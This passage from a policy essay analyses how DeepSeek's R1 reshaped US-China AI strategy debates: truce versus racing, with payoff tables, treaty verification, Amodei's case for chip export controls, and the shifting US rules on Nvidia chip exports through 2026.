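Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, went further than Lintz. In March 2025, they argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that if China had caught up, the US should race less.

They did not think China had caught up. OpenAI's o3 was still ahead of R1, and OpenAI claimed, without publishing its evidence, that DeepSeek had distilled an OpenAI model. If that was true, DeepSeek's success was weaker evidence that Chinese laboratories could build such models from scratch. But they thought the popular conclusion would be wrong even if China had caught up.

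They compared the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts at the 9.5-mile mark, with the opponent at mile 0, has good reason to run. Two runners who start side by side would do better to agree to cancel the race, giving up the chance at the money so that neither gets shot.

The same reasoning applies to governments that dislike risk. A country that is far ahead can treat victory as nearly certain. As its rival catches up, permanent defeat becomes more likely, and the race could end in either total victory or total ruin. A country that fears ruin more than it desires victory should value the race less as the gap narrows.

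Goldstein and Salib anticipated the objection that AI has no finishing line and that a bigger lead might bring a bigger reward. They accepted that a race may have momentum, with each further step ahead worth more than the one before. In their example, an AI 5 per cent better than the rival's might bring an extra 5 per cent of world output, while one 10 per cent better might bring 20 per cent. A country already in front then has a strong reason to push on. When countries are level, the next step earns the least, and the rival can cancel it by spending as much.

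This argument depends on how much a small lead is worth. If it is worth little, two evenly matched countries have little to fight over. But if a lead of a few months could decide everything, as Aschenbrenner believed it might during an intelligence explosion, a step forward is worth most when the two countries are level. The footrace is this kind of contest, since a runner can win by an inch. Goldstein and Salib can recommend a truce in that case only because the runners can cancel the race and trust each other to stay at the starting line.

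### When is a truce better than racing?

An example with assumed numbers shows how much depends on that trust. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the country that achieves it, while defeat and a disaster in which the AI escapes control are each worth 0. A truce, under which both countries get powerful AI at about the same time, is worth 60 to each. That is more than the average of 50 because a government that dislikes risk prefers a safe share to an even chance of dominance or defeat.

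value of racing = chance of winning × chance of avoiding disaster × 100

value of a truce = chance that the rival keeps it × 60

| Situation | Chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Racing | Chance that the rival keeps the truce | Truce | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead | 90% | 10% | 81 | 80% | 48 | race |
| Near-tie | 50% | 30% | 35 | 80% | 48 | truce |
| Near-tie, weak verification | 50% | 30% | 35 | 50% | 30 | race |
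| Near-tie, AI easy to control | 50% | 0% | 50 | 80% | 48 | race, barely |

If the chance of disaster is 30 per cent and a rival keeps a truce four times in five, racing is better only for a country with more than a 69 per cent chance of winning. Both countries would therefore prefer a truce only if the American chance of winning were between about 31 and 69 per cent. With a long lead, the US would refuse a truce that China would accept. On this view, DeepSeek's releases helped the case for an agreement because they moved Americans' estimates of their chance of winning towards the middle of that range.

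A country that wants a truce may still gain by breaking it. If it cheats in secret while its rival holds back, it might win nine times in ten. It would also have time to be careful, so the chance of disaster might be only 10 per cent. Cheating would then be worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81, compared with 60 for an honest truce. If getting caught returns both countries to a near-tie race worth 35, cheating is no longer the better choice once inspectors catch it a little under half the time.

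The stakes may also be lower than the footrace suggests. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of how countries might deter each other from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), doubts that even a superintelligence could easily neutralise a nuclear arsenal. Countries can isolate their launch systems from outside networks, and an attack might leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. A less decisive victory gives a country less reason to break its word. If victory is worth 75 and defeat 40, cheating secretly benefits a country only when the chance of disaster is below 16 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in the original example.

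### The case against racing before R1

Some of this argument was older than R1. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman criticised proposals for an American crash programme to build superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*. They started from the assumptions of the programme's supporters, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understood this, and argued that a race under those conditions would defeat its own purpose.

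If a superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal, China and Russia would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. If such a system escaped control, it would by assumption be stronger than any army. If its makers kept control of it, a few Americans would have enough power to carry out a coup and destroy the democracy the project was supposed to defend.

Katzke and Futerman thought the US could avoid the danger of war only if its rivals didn't know what was at stake, didn't know how close the US project was to success, or thought they could win themselves. The first would remove the reason to race. The second was unlikely, because a project of that size is hard to hide. The third requires a very close contest, in which the "safety-buffer" used to justify racing "would be completely absent". If they are right, a long lead gives the US time to work on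 safety but also gives China a reason to attack, so the US could not count on a safety margin even before DeepSeek made its lead look short.

They also disputed the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. They called it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to. In their illustration, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back:

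10*p* > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 1/9

Under these payoffs, a government needs to be only about 11 per cent confident that its rival will cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the government would need to be more than 50 per cent confident, and if it were more than 10, racing would always be the better choice and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Katzke and Futerman justify the low payoff by the dangers of war, loss of control and tyranny, which would remain even for a country that raced alone.

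Another of their examples shows how a reasonable government could still choose badly. Suppose the US sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the US does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. The US will build, and accept a 10 per cent risk to human survival. To change that decision, inspections would have to bring its estimate of the chance that China will build below 10 per cent.

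Other writers reached similar conclusions. According to Longterm Wiki, a January 2025 MIT Technology Review article argued that the race had become increasingly untenable because DeepSeek had nearly matched American systems with far less compute, and that cooperation on AI safety served American interests. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* opposes American efforts to slow Chinese developers because they could start a conflict and undo progress towards global safety rules. Alvin Wang Graylin, who has worked in AI, cybersecurity and related fields for about 35 years, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race* that American strategy may focus too much on "a single dimension of competition".

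### Would a treaty hold?

Goldstein and Salib proposed a joint American and Chinese laboratory, "something like a cross between DeepSeek and OpenAI". An American and a Chinese chief executive would run it, and the two governments would share control and tax revenue equally. If it stayed at the frontier, both countries would receive the most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would have a reason to strike before the other pulled ahead.

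In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, merging two teams into one removes the race. Keeping the joint laboratory in front would be hard, because at least four American companies were at or near the frontier in early 2025. It could stay ahead of them only if the governments gave it far more compute or restricted what the companies could build. Goldstein and Salib do not choose between these options, and say that they do not have all the answers.

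They also propose that each country tell the other about only its very best models. They cite as a precedent New START, the treaty under which the US and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. Because the treaty broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, they see a need to reduce other tensions with China, above all over Taiwan.

In the Armstrong model, openness can raise the risk of disaster. Two bitter enemies face a 67 per cent chance of disaster when both know everyone's capability, but a 50 per cent chance under the same conditions when neither knows anyone's, including its own. Teams that learn they are level cut corners on safety. The model does not include a treaty, though. Inspectors who confirm that a country is not training a forbidden system give its rival a reason to slow down, whereas a report that the country has just drawn level gives the rival a reason to hurry. An agreement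 would therefore need a great deal of information about compliance and as little as possible about how close the rivals are.

Arms control often fails for a related reason. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that governments reject inspections thorough enough to prove compliance because such inspections also reveal military secrets. The problem is worst for a technology that armies and businesses use in the same form, so Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on AI in general would probably fail. They are hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence alone, because building it would require enormous data centres that satellites can see and that a country could keep apart from its ordinary military computing.

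DeepSeek weakened this hope. Katzke and Futerman had already written that verification would become harder if better algorithms greatly reduced the size of the necessary training runs. Goldstein and Salib replied that a company able to match o1 with a small cluster could do far better with a large one, so the most powerful models would still require conspicuous construction.

Their reply works if what matters is who has the best model, but not if AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability, because the compute needed to reach a fixed level keeps falling. Suppose reaching that level takes 100,000 chips today, and the requirement falls fourfold each year, which was Amodei's guess at how fast costs were falling. It would take 6,250 chips after two years and about 2,048, the number on which DeepSeek trained V3, in less than three. A treaty limiting cluster size would have to tighten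 its limit every year, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller buildings.

Aschenbrenner objected that each side would be tempted to cheat, and that objection would remain even if inspectors could find every building. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of his *Situational Awareness* essays, he called the danger "breakout", a sudden dash by one side to superintelligence. He asked how the climate treaties had gone, and thought AI was a much harder problem.

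Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and Katzke and Futerman assume it for the sake of argument. They disagree about how dangerous building it would be for a country with no close rival that could take its time. Aschenbrenner thinks such a country could probably make its systems safe, so breaking a treaty offers an enormous prize at a tolerable risk. Katzke and Futerman think a lone developer would still face the dangers of attack from abroad, a system it might not be able to control, and a seizure of power at home. In the payoff example, secret cheating stops being attractive when the chance of disaster for an unhurried country passes one in three, and nobody knows whether the real chance is higher or lower than that.

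But R1 also cast doubt on Aschenbrenner's own plan, which was to offer China a deal once it was clear that the US would win. The example supports him on one point, since a country with a 10 per cent chance of winning would gladly accept a truce. But if the US is only a few months ahead, it may never be clear that it will win. Amodei faced the same difficulty. He told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead on safety, while an even match would leave "a very bad dilemma where there are no options". A truce would be an option if it could hold, but Amodei put his hopes in export controls that would restore the lead.

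A more hostile reply comes from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, which says that Beijing strongly favours international arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. It argues that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that its own members did not have to. The institute compares this to German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements.

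Outsiders can indeed check an American company's compliance far more easily than a Chinese company's. But the National Institute for Public Policy also says China wants a truce because it knows it is behind in several critical areas. A country that is behind and unlikely to win gains from a truce that both sides honor, so wanting one is weak evidence of a plan to cheat. Inspections matter more than motives here, because a country has little to gain from cheating if it expects inspectors to catch it.

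### What did China want?

Both sides of this dispute make claims about China's intentions, but the evidence from around the time of R1 was thin. China had publicly aimed since at least 2018 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Much of the forum discussion *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI* is an argument about whether that goal amounts to a race for superintelligence. Its author took DeepSeek's success as proof that Chinese developers were not pausing and did not find the case for a pause persuasive. Others replied that a government can want excellent language models and to keep up with the West without believing that anything like superintelligence is near.

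One participant had searched the 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for evidence that China was racing towards AGI. The report recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AGI, and a commissioner told Reuters that China was racing towards it. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the sections that recommended an American race. He thought that V3 and R1 had not advanced the frontier of capability and were not evidence that China's government was racing, though he believed that DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI. He would change his mind if the government did something dramatic, such as gathering a large share of the country's compute into a state project.

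China's rulers might also have their own reasons for caution. A commenter on Lintz's post thought that the leaders of China and Russia mainly fear rebellion, and might stop racing if the US and Britain did, since AI could help rebels as well as the police. He suggested helping both governments get surveillance technology so that they would have less reason to develop their own, but claimed only "a tiny shred of hope" for the plan. A participant in the other discussion said that the Party values stability and control, so it is unlikely to be the first to build unsafe AI. This participant also saw China as a fast follower and thought that the American race looked even more dangerous than before.

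These guesses about Beijing create problems for both arguments. If China's leaders do not believe that a few months' lead in AI could decide the balance of power, they are not tempted by the breakout Aschenbrenner fears, but they also have little reason to admit foreign inspectors. If they do believe it, they have a reason to negotiate and a stronger reason to cheat. An American crash programme could persuade them that such a lead matters that much.

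DeepSeek's conduct is better evidence than these guesses. Liang Wenfeng complained about the chip embargo, and his company published its weights and training recipe and said it wanted to do the same with AGI. A company in a secret race for military dominance would have kept them secret. However, the Chinese government could end that openness whenever it chose. Publishing everything also makes a treaty between two governments harder to enforce, because every other country can use what the two agree to restrict.

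## Why did others conclude that chip export controls had become more urgent?

Lintz doubted that export controls would work in time. In the same week of January 2025, Amodei wrote in an essay that DeepSeek's releases had made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". There he defended them on grounds of military and political power. In an interview that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in early February, he gave a different reason, that controls would give the US time to make its own AI safe.

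### Amodei's two arguments

In the essay, Amodei started from the view that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on better models. He thought that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips by then, but did not know whether China would.

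Amodei thought that if China got millions of chips, the world would be bipolar, with very powerful AI on both sides. He feared that China could then direct more of its talent and capital to military uses and, with its large industrial base, take the lead in everything. If China did not get the chips, the world would be unipolar for at least a while, with such AI only in the US and its allies. He considered well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep millions of chips out of China, so he thought they would largely determine which of these happened.

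Amodei hoped that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help to build better AI systems. That happens only if the leader keeps building them, and his essay doesn't mention using the lead to be careful. He added in a footnote that he wanted to deny authoritarian governments military dominance, not the medical and scientific benefits of AI. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* objected that he had reduced the future to a choice between all-powerful American AI and all-powerful Chinese AI, and asked whether Americans could not start by stopping their own companies from turning AI into weapons.

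In the interview, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he had come to support the controls after years of warning about AI races. Amodei replied that almost nothing would stop two evenly matched countries from pushing ahead with AI, because it has so much economic and military value. With a two-year lead, he said, the US could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. He did not think a lead of more than two years was possible, and said the US should aim for two.

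The US can lengthen its lead by speeding up, which leaves it less time to be careful, or by slowing China down. The table compares the two approaches, assuming that the US would build a dangerous system in 30 months and that China is eight months behind.

| Policy | US gets there | China gets there | Lead | US date after a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | month 30 | month 38 | 8 months | month 36 |
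| US speeds up | month 14 | month 38 | 24 months | month 20 |
| Controls slow China | month 30 | month 54 | 24 months | month 36 |

In this comparison, export controls and acceleration both produce a two-year lead, but controls give the US 16 more months to prepare. Acceleration would probably produce a smaller lead in practice, because a fast follower would speed up too. Amodei expected the US would need some acceleration anyway, and conceded that the whole plan "may be futile".

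Amodei also had an answer to the problem that American companies race each other. He said that one law can bind all the Western companies, whereas no authority stands above the US and China. Opponents of AI safety bills in the US had argued that China would jump ahead if American companies slowed down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". A longer lead would remove that argument, but it would not make Congress pass a law. Amodei also did not explain why a government that had worked hard for a two-year lead would choose to give up a quarter of it.

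By Aschenbrenner's figures, the US could still use six months of a two-year lead for a delay if its algorithms were stolen, but not if the finished model were stolen. Amodei thought that keeping model weights from foreign governments for two years would be hard but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from AI systems that had become good at cybersecurity. He also thought that a thief could easily run a stolen model but would find it much harder to develop the next one from it, because the original developer had fitted the model to its own computers.

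Amodei supported talks with China but expected little from them, perhaps enough to make things 10 per cent safer. He did not think the existing arguments about AI risk were nearly strong enough to make two rival superpowers stop. He told people who wanted a pause that they should first produce evidence strong enough to do that.

### Why cheaper training need not make chips less valuable

Heim and Huang separated two effects of a more efficient training method. The access effect is that a company with few chips can now build a model that used to need many. The performance effect is that a company with many chips can build a better model than before.

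Amodei used round numbers to show how the effects fit together. Suppose a model trained for $1 million solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent, and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points, so each doubling adds about six. Now suppose someone finds a method that doubles the effect of each dollar spent on training.

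| Training budget | Before the new method | After it |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 34% | 40% |
| $100 million | 60% | 66% |

The smaller company reaches 40 per cent for half the old price, which is the access effect. The larger one gets a model that would previously have cost $200 million. Both gain six points, so the gap between them stays at 26 points.

Just Security went further and claimed that DeepSeek's advances made compute more important. The arithmetic shows only that compute is as important as before, since doubling the budget adds six points with or without the new method. The stronger claim holds only if points near the top are worth more than those lower down. Amodei believes they are, because he thinks the most capable systems will be worth much more than the rest.

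Because of the access effect, a country with few chips eventually reaches any given level of capability, so controls can delay a rival but cannot stop it. Heim and Huang accepted that AI capabilities would inevitably spread, and thought governments should use the delay to build defences against harmful uses.

A rough calculation gives the length of the delay. If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a company with a quarter of the leader's compute can match the leader's model one year later, when the same model needs only a quarter as much. More generally:

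lead in months = 12 × log₄(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

| Compute advantage | Lead | Source of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 times | 6 to 10 months | Amodei's comparison of the big American developers with DeepSeek, January 2025 |
| 10 times | 20 months | hundreds of thousands of chips against tens of thousands, from Heim and Huang |
| 16 times | 24 months | the advantage that a two-year lead requires |
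| 20 times | 26 months | a million chips against DeepSeek's reported 50,000 |

The top row agrees with Amodei's estimate that V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older, but both figures are his, so the agreement is weak support for the formula. The formula also assumes that both sides use equally good methods and put the same share of their chips into their largest model. If costs fell tenfold a year, a sixteenfold advantage would give a lead of only about 14 months. Chip controls would therefore give a shorter lead during an intelligence explosion, when algorithms might improve very quickly.

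On these assumptions, a two-year lead required the American advantage in compute to grow from two or three times to about sixteen times. Amodei therefore cared much more about whether China could get millions of chips than about the tens of thousands DeepSeek already had.

### Compute for running models

Heim and Huang wrote that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their compute to run models for customers, and that reasoning models need still more. Export controls can seldom prevent a particular training run, but a shortage of chips limits how many people a company can serve and how many experiments it can run.

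Running models had also become part of training them. In reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's, a model writes many answers to each problem, which takes the same kind of computation as answering customers. Companies also use existing models to write training examples for new ones. Chips that are good at running models therefore help companies improve them.

In January 2025, Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H20. It was slower at training than the chips Americans used, but it was good at running models, which depends more on fast memory than on raw arithmetic. The US had restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory a month earlier, and Heim and Huang thought it inconsistent to keep selling a chip that included it. Amodei also wanted a ban on the H20. He thought DeepSeek might have used H20s in the second stage of R1's training, though not to train V3.

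### What DeepSeek's chips showed about the rules

The US government introduced its controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. One of their goals was to impair Chinese AI and supercomputing by cutting off high-end chips, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

These rules limited a combination of a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's best chip, the H100, was over the limit. The company then made the H800, which had slower connections and could be exported to China. Amodei said that Anthropic noticed quite early that developers could train models in ways that got around the slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, closed the gap a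 year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

DeepSeek reportedly had chips from every stage of this history. The best-known account is from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. DeepSeek had not confirmed it.

| Chip | Reported number | When China could legally buy it | How DeepSeek could have obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | before October 2022 | before the controls existed |
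| H800 | part of a further 40,000 | until October 2023 | through the gap in the first rules |
| H20 | the rest of the 40,000 | still legal in January 2025 | by ordinary purchase |
| H100 | about 10,000 | never | by smuggling or through a company in another country |

The A100s belong to an older generation and are not part of the 50,000 total. Accounts differed on which chips made up that total. Heim and Huang wrote that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 H800s, and Amodei had said in interviews that it had 50,000 H100s, a claim he corrected in his essay. The difference matters because having H800s would mean that DeepSeek had broken no rules, while having that many H100s would mean large-scale smuggling. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

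Amodei took DeepSeek's mix of chips as evidence that the controls were working, since a company with a free choice would have bought only H100s. Liang's complaint about the chip embargo supports this view. But Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek did not have substantially fewer resources than the American companies. If so, the controls had slightly lowered the quality of DeepSeek's chips and hardly limited their number.

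RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) drew the more careful conclusion that DeepSeek had revealed gaps in the early rules without showing that controls could not work. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* took the opposite side. In testimony to the House science committee, CSIS analyst Gregory Allen found some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but he rejected the claim that DeepSeek had made large numbers of advanced chips unnecessary.

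The timing of DeepSeek's success helps the defenders of the controls. Heim and Huang date the real restrictions from October 2023, only 15 months before R1. Chinese companies were still using data centres full of chips they had bought earlier, while American companies were building much larger data centres. Heim and Huang expected the controls to hurt when Chinese companies needed to expand or replace their equipment. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was therefore poor evidence of whether the controls would work later.

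### The objections

Many people thought that scarcity had made DeepSeek efficient and that the controls had backfired. Yasir Atalan, a CSIS researcher, wrote in *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that controls would limit the growth of China's AI industry but "cannot kill innovation". An article in The Wire China replied that if a shortage of compute led to better ideas, start-ups with few chips would be ahead of DeepSeek, which had spent over $500 million on chips. Heim and Huang added that developers find efficient methods by running many experiments, which takes a lot of compute.

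The objection is partly right, because a company with slow connections between its chips has more reason to schedule data transfers as carefully as DeepSeek did. But V3's cost was close to the existing trend, so scarcity does not seem to have produced an unusual efficiency gain.

A related safety worry is that export controls might speed up AI worldwide. The LessWrong user Archimedes suggested this in *Archimedes's Shortform*, reasoning that Chinese developers short of compute would concentrate on efficiency and publish their methods, which American companies would then apply to far more chips. If this effect were large, controls would take away some of the time that Amodei hoped they would provide. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that compute for experiments is one of the main causes of better algorithms, so the controls probably slow progress more than they speed it up.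 His argument is plausible, but neither gave a measurement.

Nvidia argued that each chip it could not sell in China was a sale for Huawei. Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but he thought this hardly mattered. He expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest, and he did not expect Huawei's chips to come close to American ones by then.

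There is good evidence that Chinese companies have turned to domestic chips. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* concluded that American restrictions had accelerated Chinese investment and workarounds. TrendForce, a market research firm, projected that domestic chips would reach 50 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. But a rising domestic share does not mean China has more compute. If China made 300,000 chips and imported 700,000, the domestic share would be 30 per cent. If imports then fell to 300,000, the share would rise to 50 per cent while the total fell by 40 per cent.

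Amodei answered the objection about smuggling more confidently than any other. He wrote that the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and that people can hide $1 billion of trade but not $10 billion or $100 billion. Smuggled chips have continued to turn up in China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip than the H100, had been found in a data centre that China Telecom used.

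But Chinese companies could use chips without smuggling them, by renting time on chips in other countries, which the rules on physical exports did not cover. When Schneider raised this with Amodei, he was less worried about renting because the US could cut off access at once, though he thought renting would have to end before AI became very powerful. He acknowledged that a company that loses access keeps any model it has already trained.

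The strength of Lintz's objection about short timelines depends on which controls he meant. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment take many years to matter, because they limit what Chinese factories can produce later. A ban on finished chips affects the next data centre a Chinese company wants to build, and a ban on renting chips can take effect within months. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for equipment restrictions more than the case for either ban. But if timelines are short, Chinese companies could still use the chips they already have, which neither ban affects.

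The objection that controls provoke a race is harder to test. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, controls that tripled the lead would still make the leader more cautious unless they also tripled the enmity. Nobody has measured this enmity, but there is some evidence of how China's government reacts to controls. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that when the US tightened its rules in November 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry condemned them and promised to take any necessary countermeasures.

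Later that week, however, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The new controls did not prevent that agreement, but it was an easy one because neither government had to stop developing anything.

Critics also pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest. GenAI Assembling's *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* noted that Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model and that DeepSeek sold its models far more cheaply. The essay also wrongly accused Amodei of relying on rumours of smuggled chips to deny that V3 had cost $6 million, a figure he had accepted for the sake of argument.

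Anthropic still has an interest in the controls, because it gains if a cheap competitor cannot get chips. Nvidia had the opposite interest. At a hearing in December 2026, Senator Jim Banks told its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's bill to give American buyers priority, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. These motives are a reason to be cautious about claims that only the companies can verify. The arithmetic about compute and the US lead is the same whoever presents it, and analysts with no model to sell also argued for stronger controls.

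### What the US government did

US policy on chip exports to China fluctuated after R1. The table shows the best Nvidia AI chip that Chinese companies could legally buy from the US in each period.

| Period | Best legal chip | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | first controls |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20, once Nvidia had introduced it | rules closed the H800 gap |
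| April to July 2025 | none of these | Trump administration halted H20 sales |
| July to December 2025 | H20 | administration reversed the halt |
| January to November 2026 | H200, with a licence | case-by-case approval |

Amodei, Heim and Huang had asked for the halt on H20 exports to China, which lasted three months, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best chip, if the US government received a payment. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the arrangement. The H200 is more capable than the H20, and the announcement came less than a year after R1 had seemed to strengthen the case for tighter rules.

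The Bureau of Industry and Security formally changed the policy in January, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had presumed they would refuse licences for such chips, but now judged each application separately. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers received, and buyers had to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that chips passing through the US to China faced a 25 per cent tariff.

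Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for the controls, defended the change by saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Three people told The Information that he later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

The Chinese government then kept most of the chips out. In July 2026, more buyers had American licences but deliveries were still negligible, as Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). In August, China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was thought to have an American licence for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November,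 several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China of H200s and related chips in the three months to 25 October. If those sales had included all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the chips would have cost $4,000 each. But Amodei's estimate for DeepSeek's chips comes to about $20,000 each, so most of the stock must have been sold in other quarters or not yet sold. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China but did not say why, The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

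The day before, the Commerce Department had finally restricted the renting of advanced chips. Suppliers need a licence to provide these chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) put the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, a little over a third of the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems and gives existing operators 90 days to obtain a licence.

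The department also began requiring licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It formally withdrew the Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to much of the world. Officials had never enforced the rule.

A scandal had helped to change the mood. Huang resigned as chief executive in November, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and returned eleven days later. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented computing power to Chinese customers. The US suspected it of diverting chips to China, Tang reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

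By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, though none was yet law. The AI Overwatch Act would bar, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking tools by Dutch and Japanese companies as well as American ones.

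### Did the controls preserve a lead?

This history is a poor test of the controls because the rules changed five times in four years. The one full halt on Nvidia's Chinese sales lasted three months, too short to affect a company that already had a stock of chips. But the US kept Blackwell and later chips off the legal market in China throughout, so Chinese developers could not buy at home what American companies were buying in very large numbers.

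In 2026, though, much of China's chip shortage came from its own import policy rather than American controls. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong were twelve times as many chips as DeepSeek reportedly had in January 2025. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused the H200 even before Nvidia stopped shipping it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

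Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, cited the small number of H200 orders as a sign that China was building its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. But he had a policy to defend, and the small number of orders could equally mean that Chinese officials thought domestic chips were good enough, or that they would accept slower progress now in exchange for independence later.

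The best evidence that Chinese companies were short of compute is the effort they made to get more. They rented chips in Southeast Asia, at some legal and political risk, and ten of them had American approval to buy H200s. Companies with enough good chips at home would have had little reason to do either. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, while Nvidia expected no loss because other customers were waiting. The forecast covers more than Chinese tenants, but it still suggests that the trade was far larger than the $10 billion that Amodei had thought would be hard to hide, and most of it could be done openly because renting was legal.

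It is impossible to calculate how many months of lead the controls provided, because no public figures show how much compute Chinese developers rented abroad. Suppose they owned one-sixteenth as much compute as their American rivals. By the formula above, the US would be 24 months ahead. If they also rented three times the amount they owned, the US advantage in compute would fall to four times and the lead to 12 months. The controls probably made compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, as Liang and Tsai both said, but for most of the period they did not stop developers from renting chips abroad, the easiest way around them.

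## Why did others conclude that the US should speed up, and what became of safety in that argument?

Amodei wanted to lengthen the American lead by slowing China down, but Donald Trump and his advisers concluded from R1 that American companies should go faster. On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, Trump told a dinner of House Republicans in Miami that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries". He also said a cheaper way to build AI could be a positive development because American companies would spend less for the same result, and he promised to "unleash our tech companies", Townhall reported.

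R1 gave Trump a new reason for this policy but did not cause it. In the same speech, he said that he had revoked Joe Biden's AI regulations the week before, according to The Daily Wire's *'Should Be A Wake-Up Call'*. Biden's order had imposed basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies, as the law professors Arbel and Tokson note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026).

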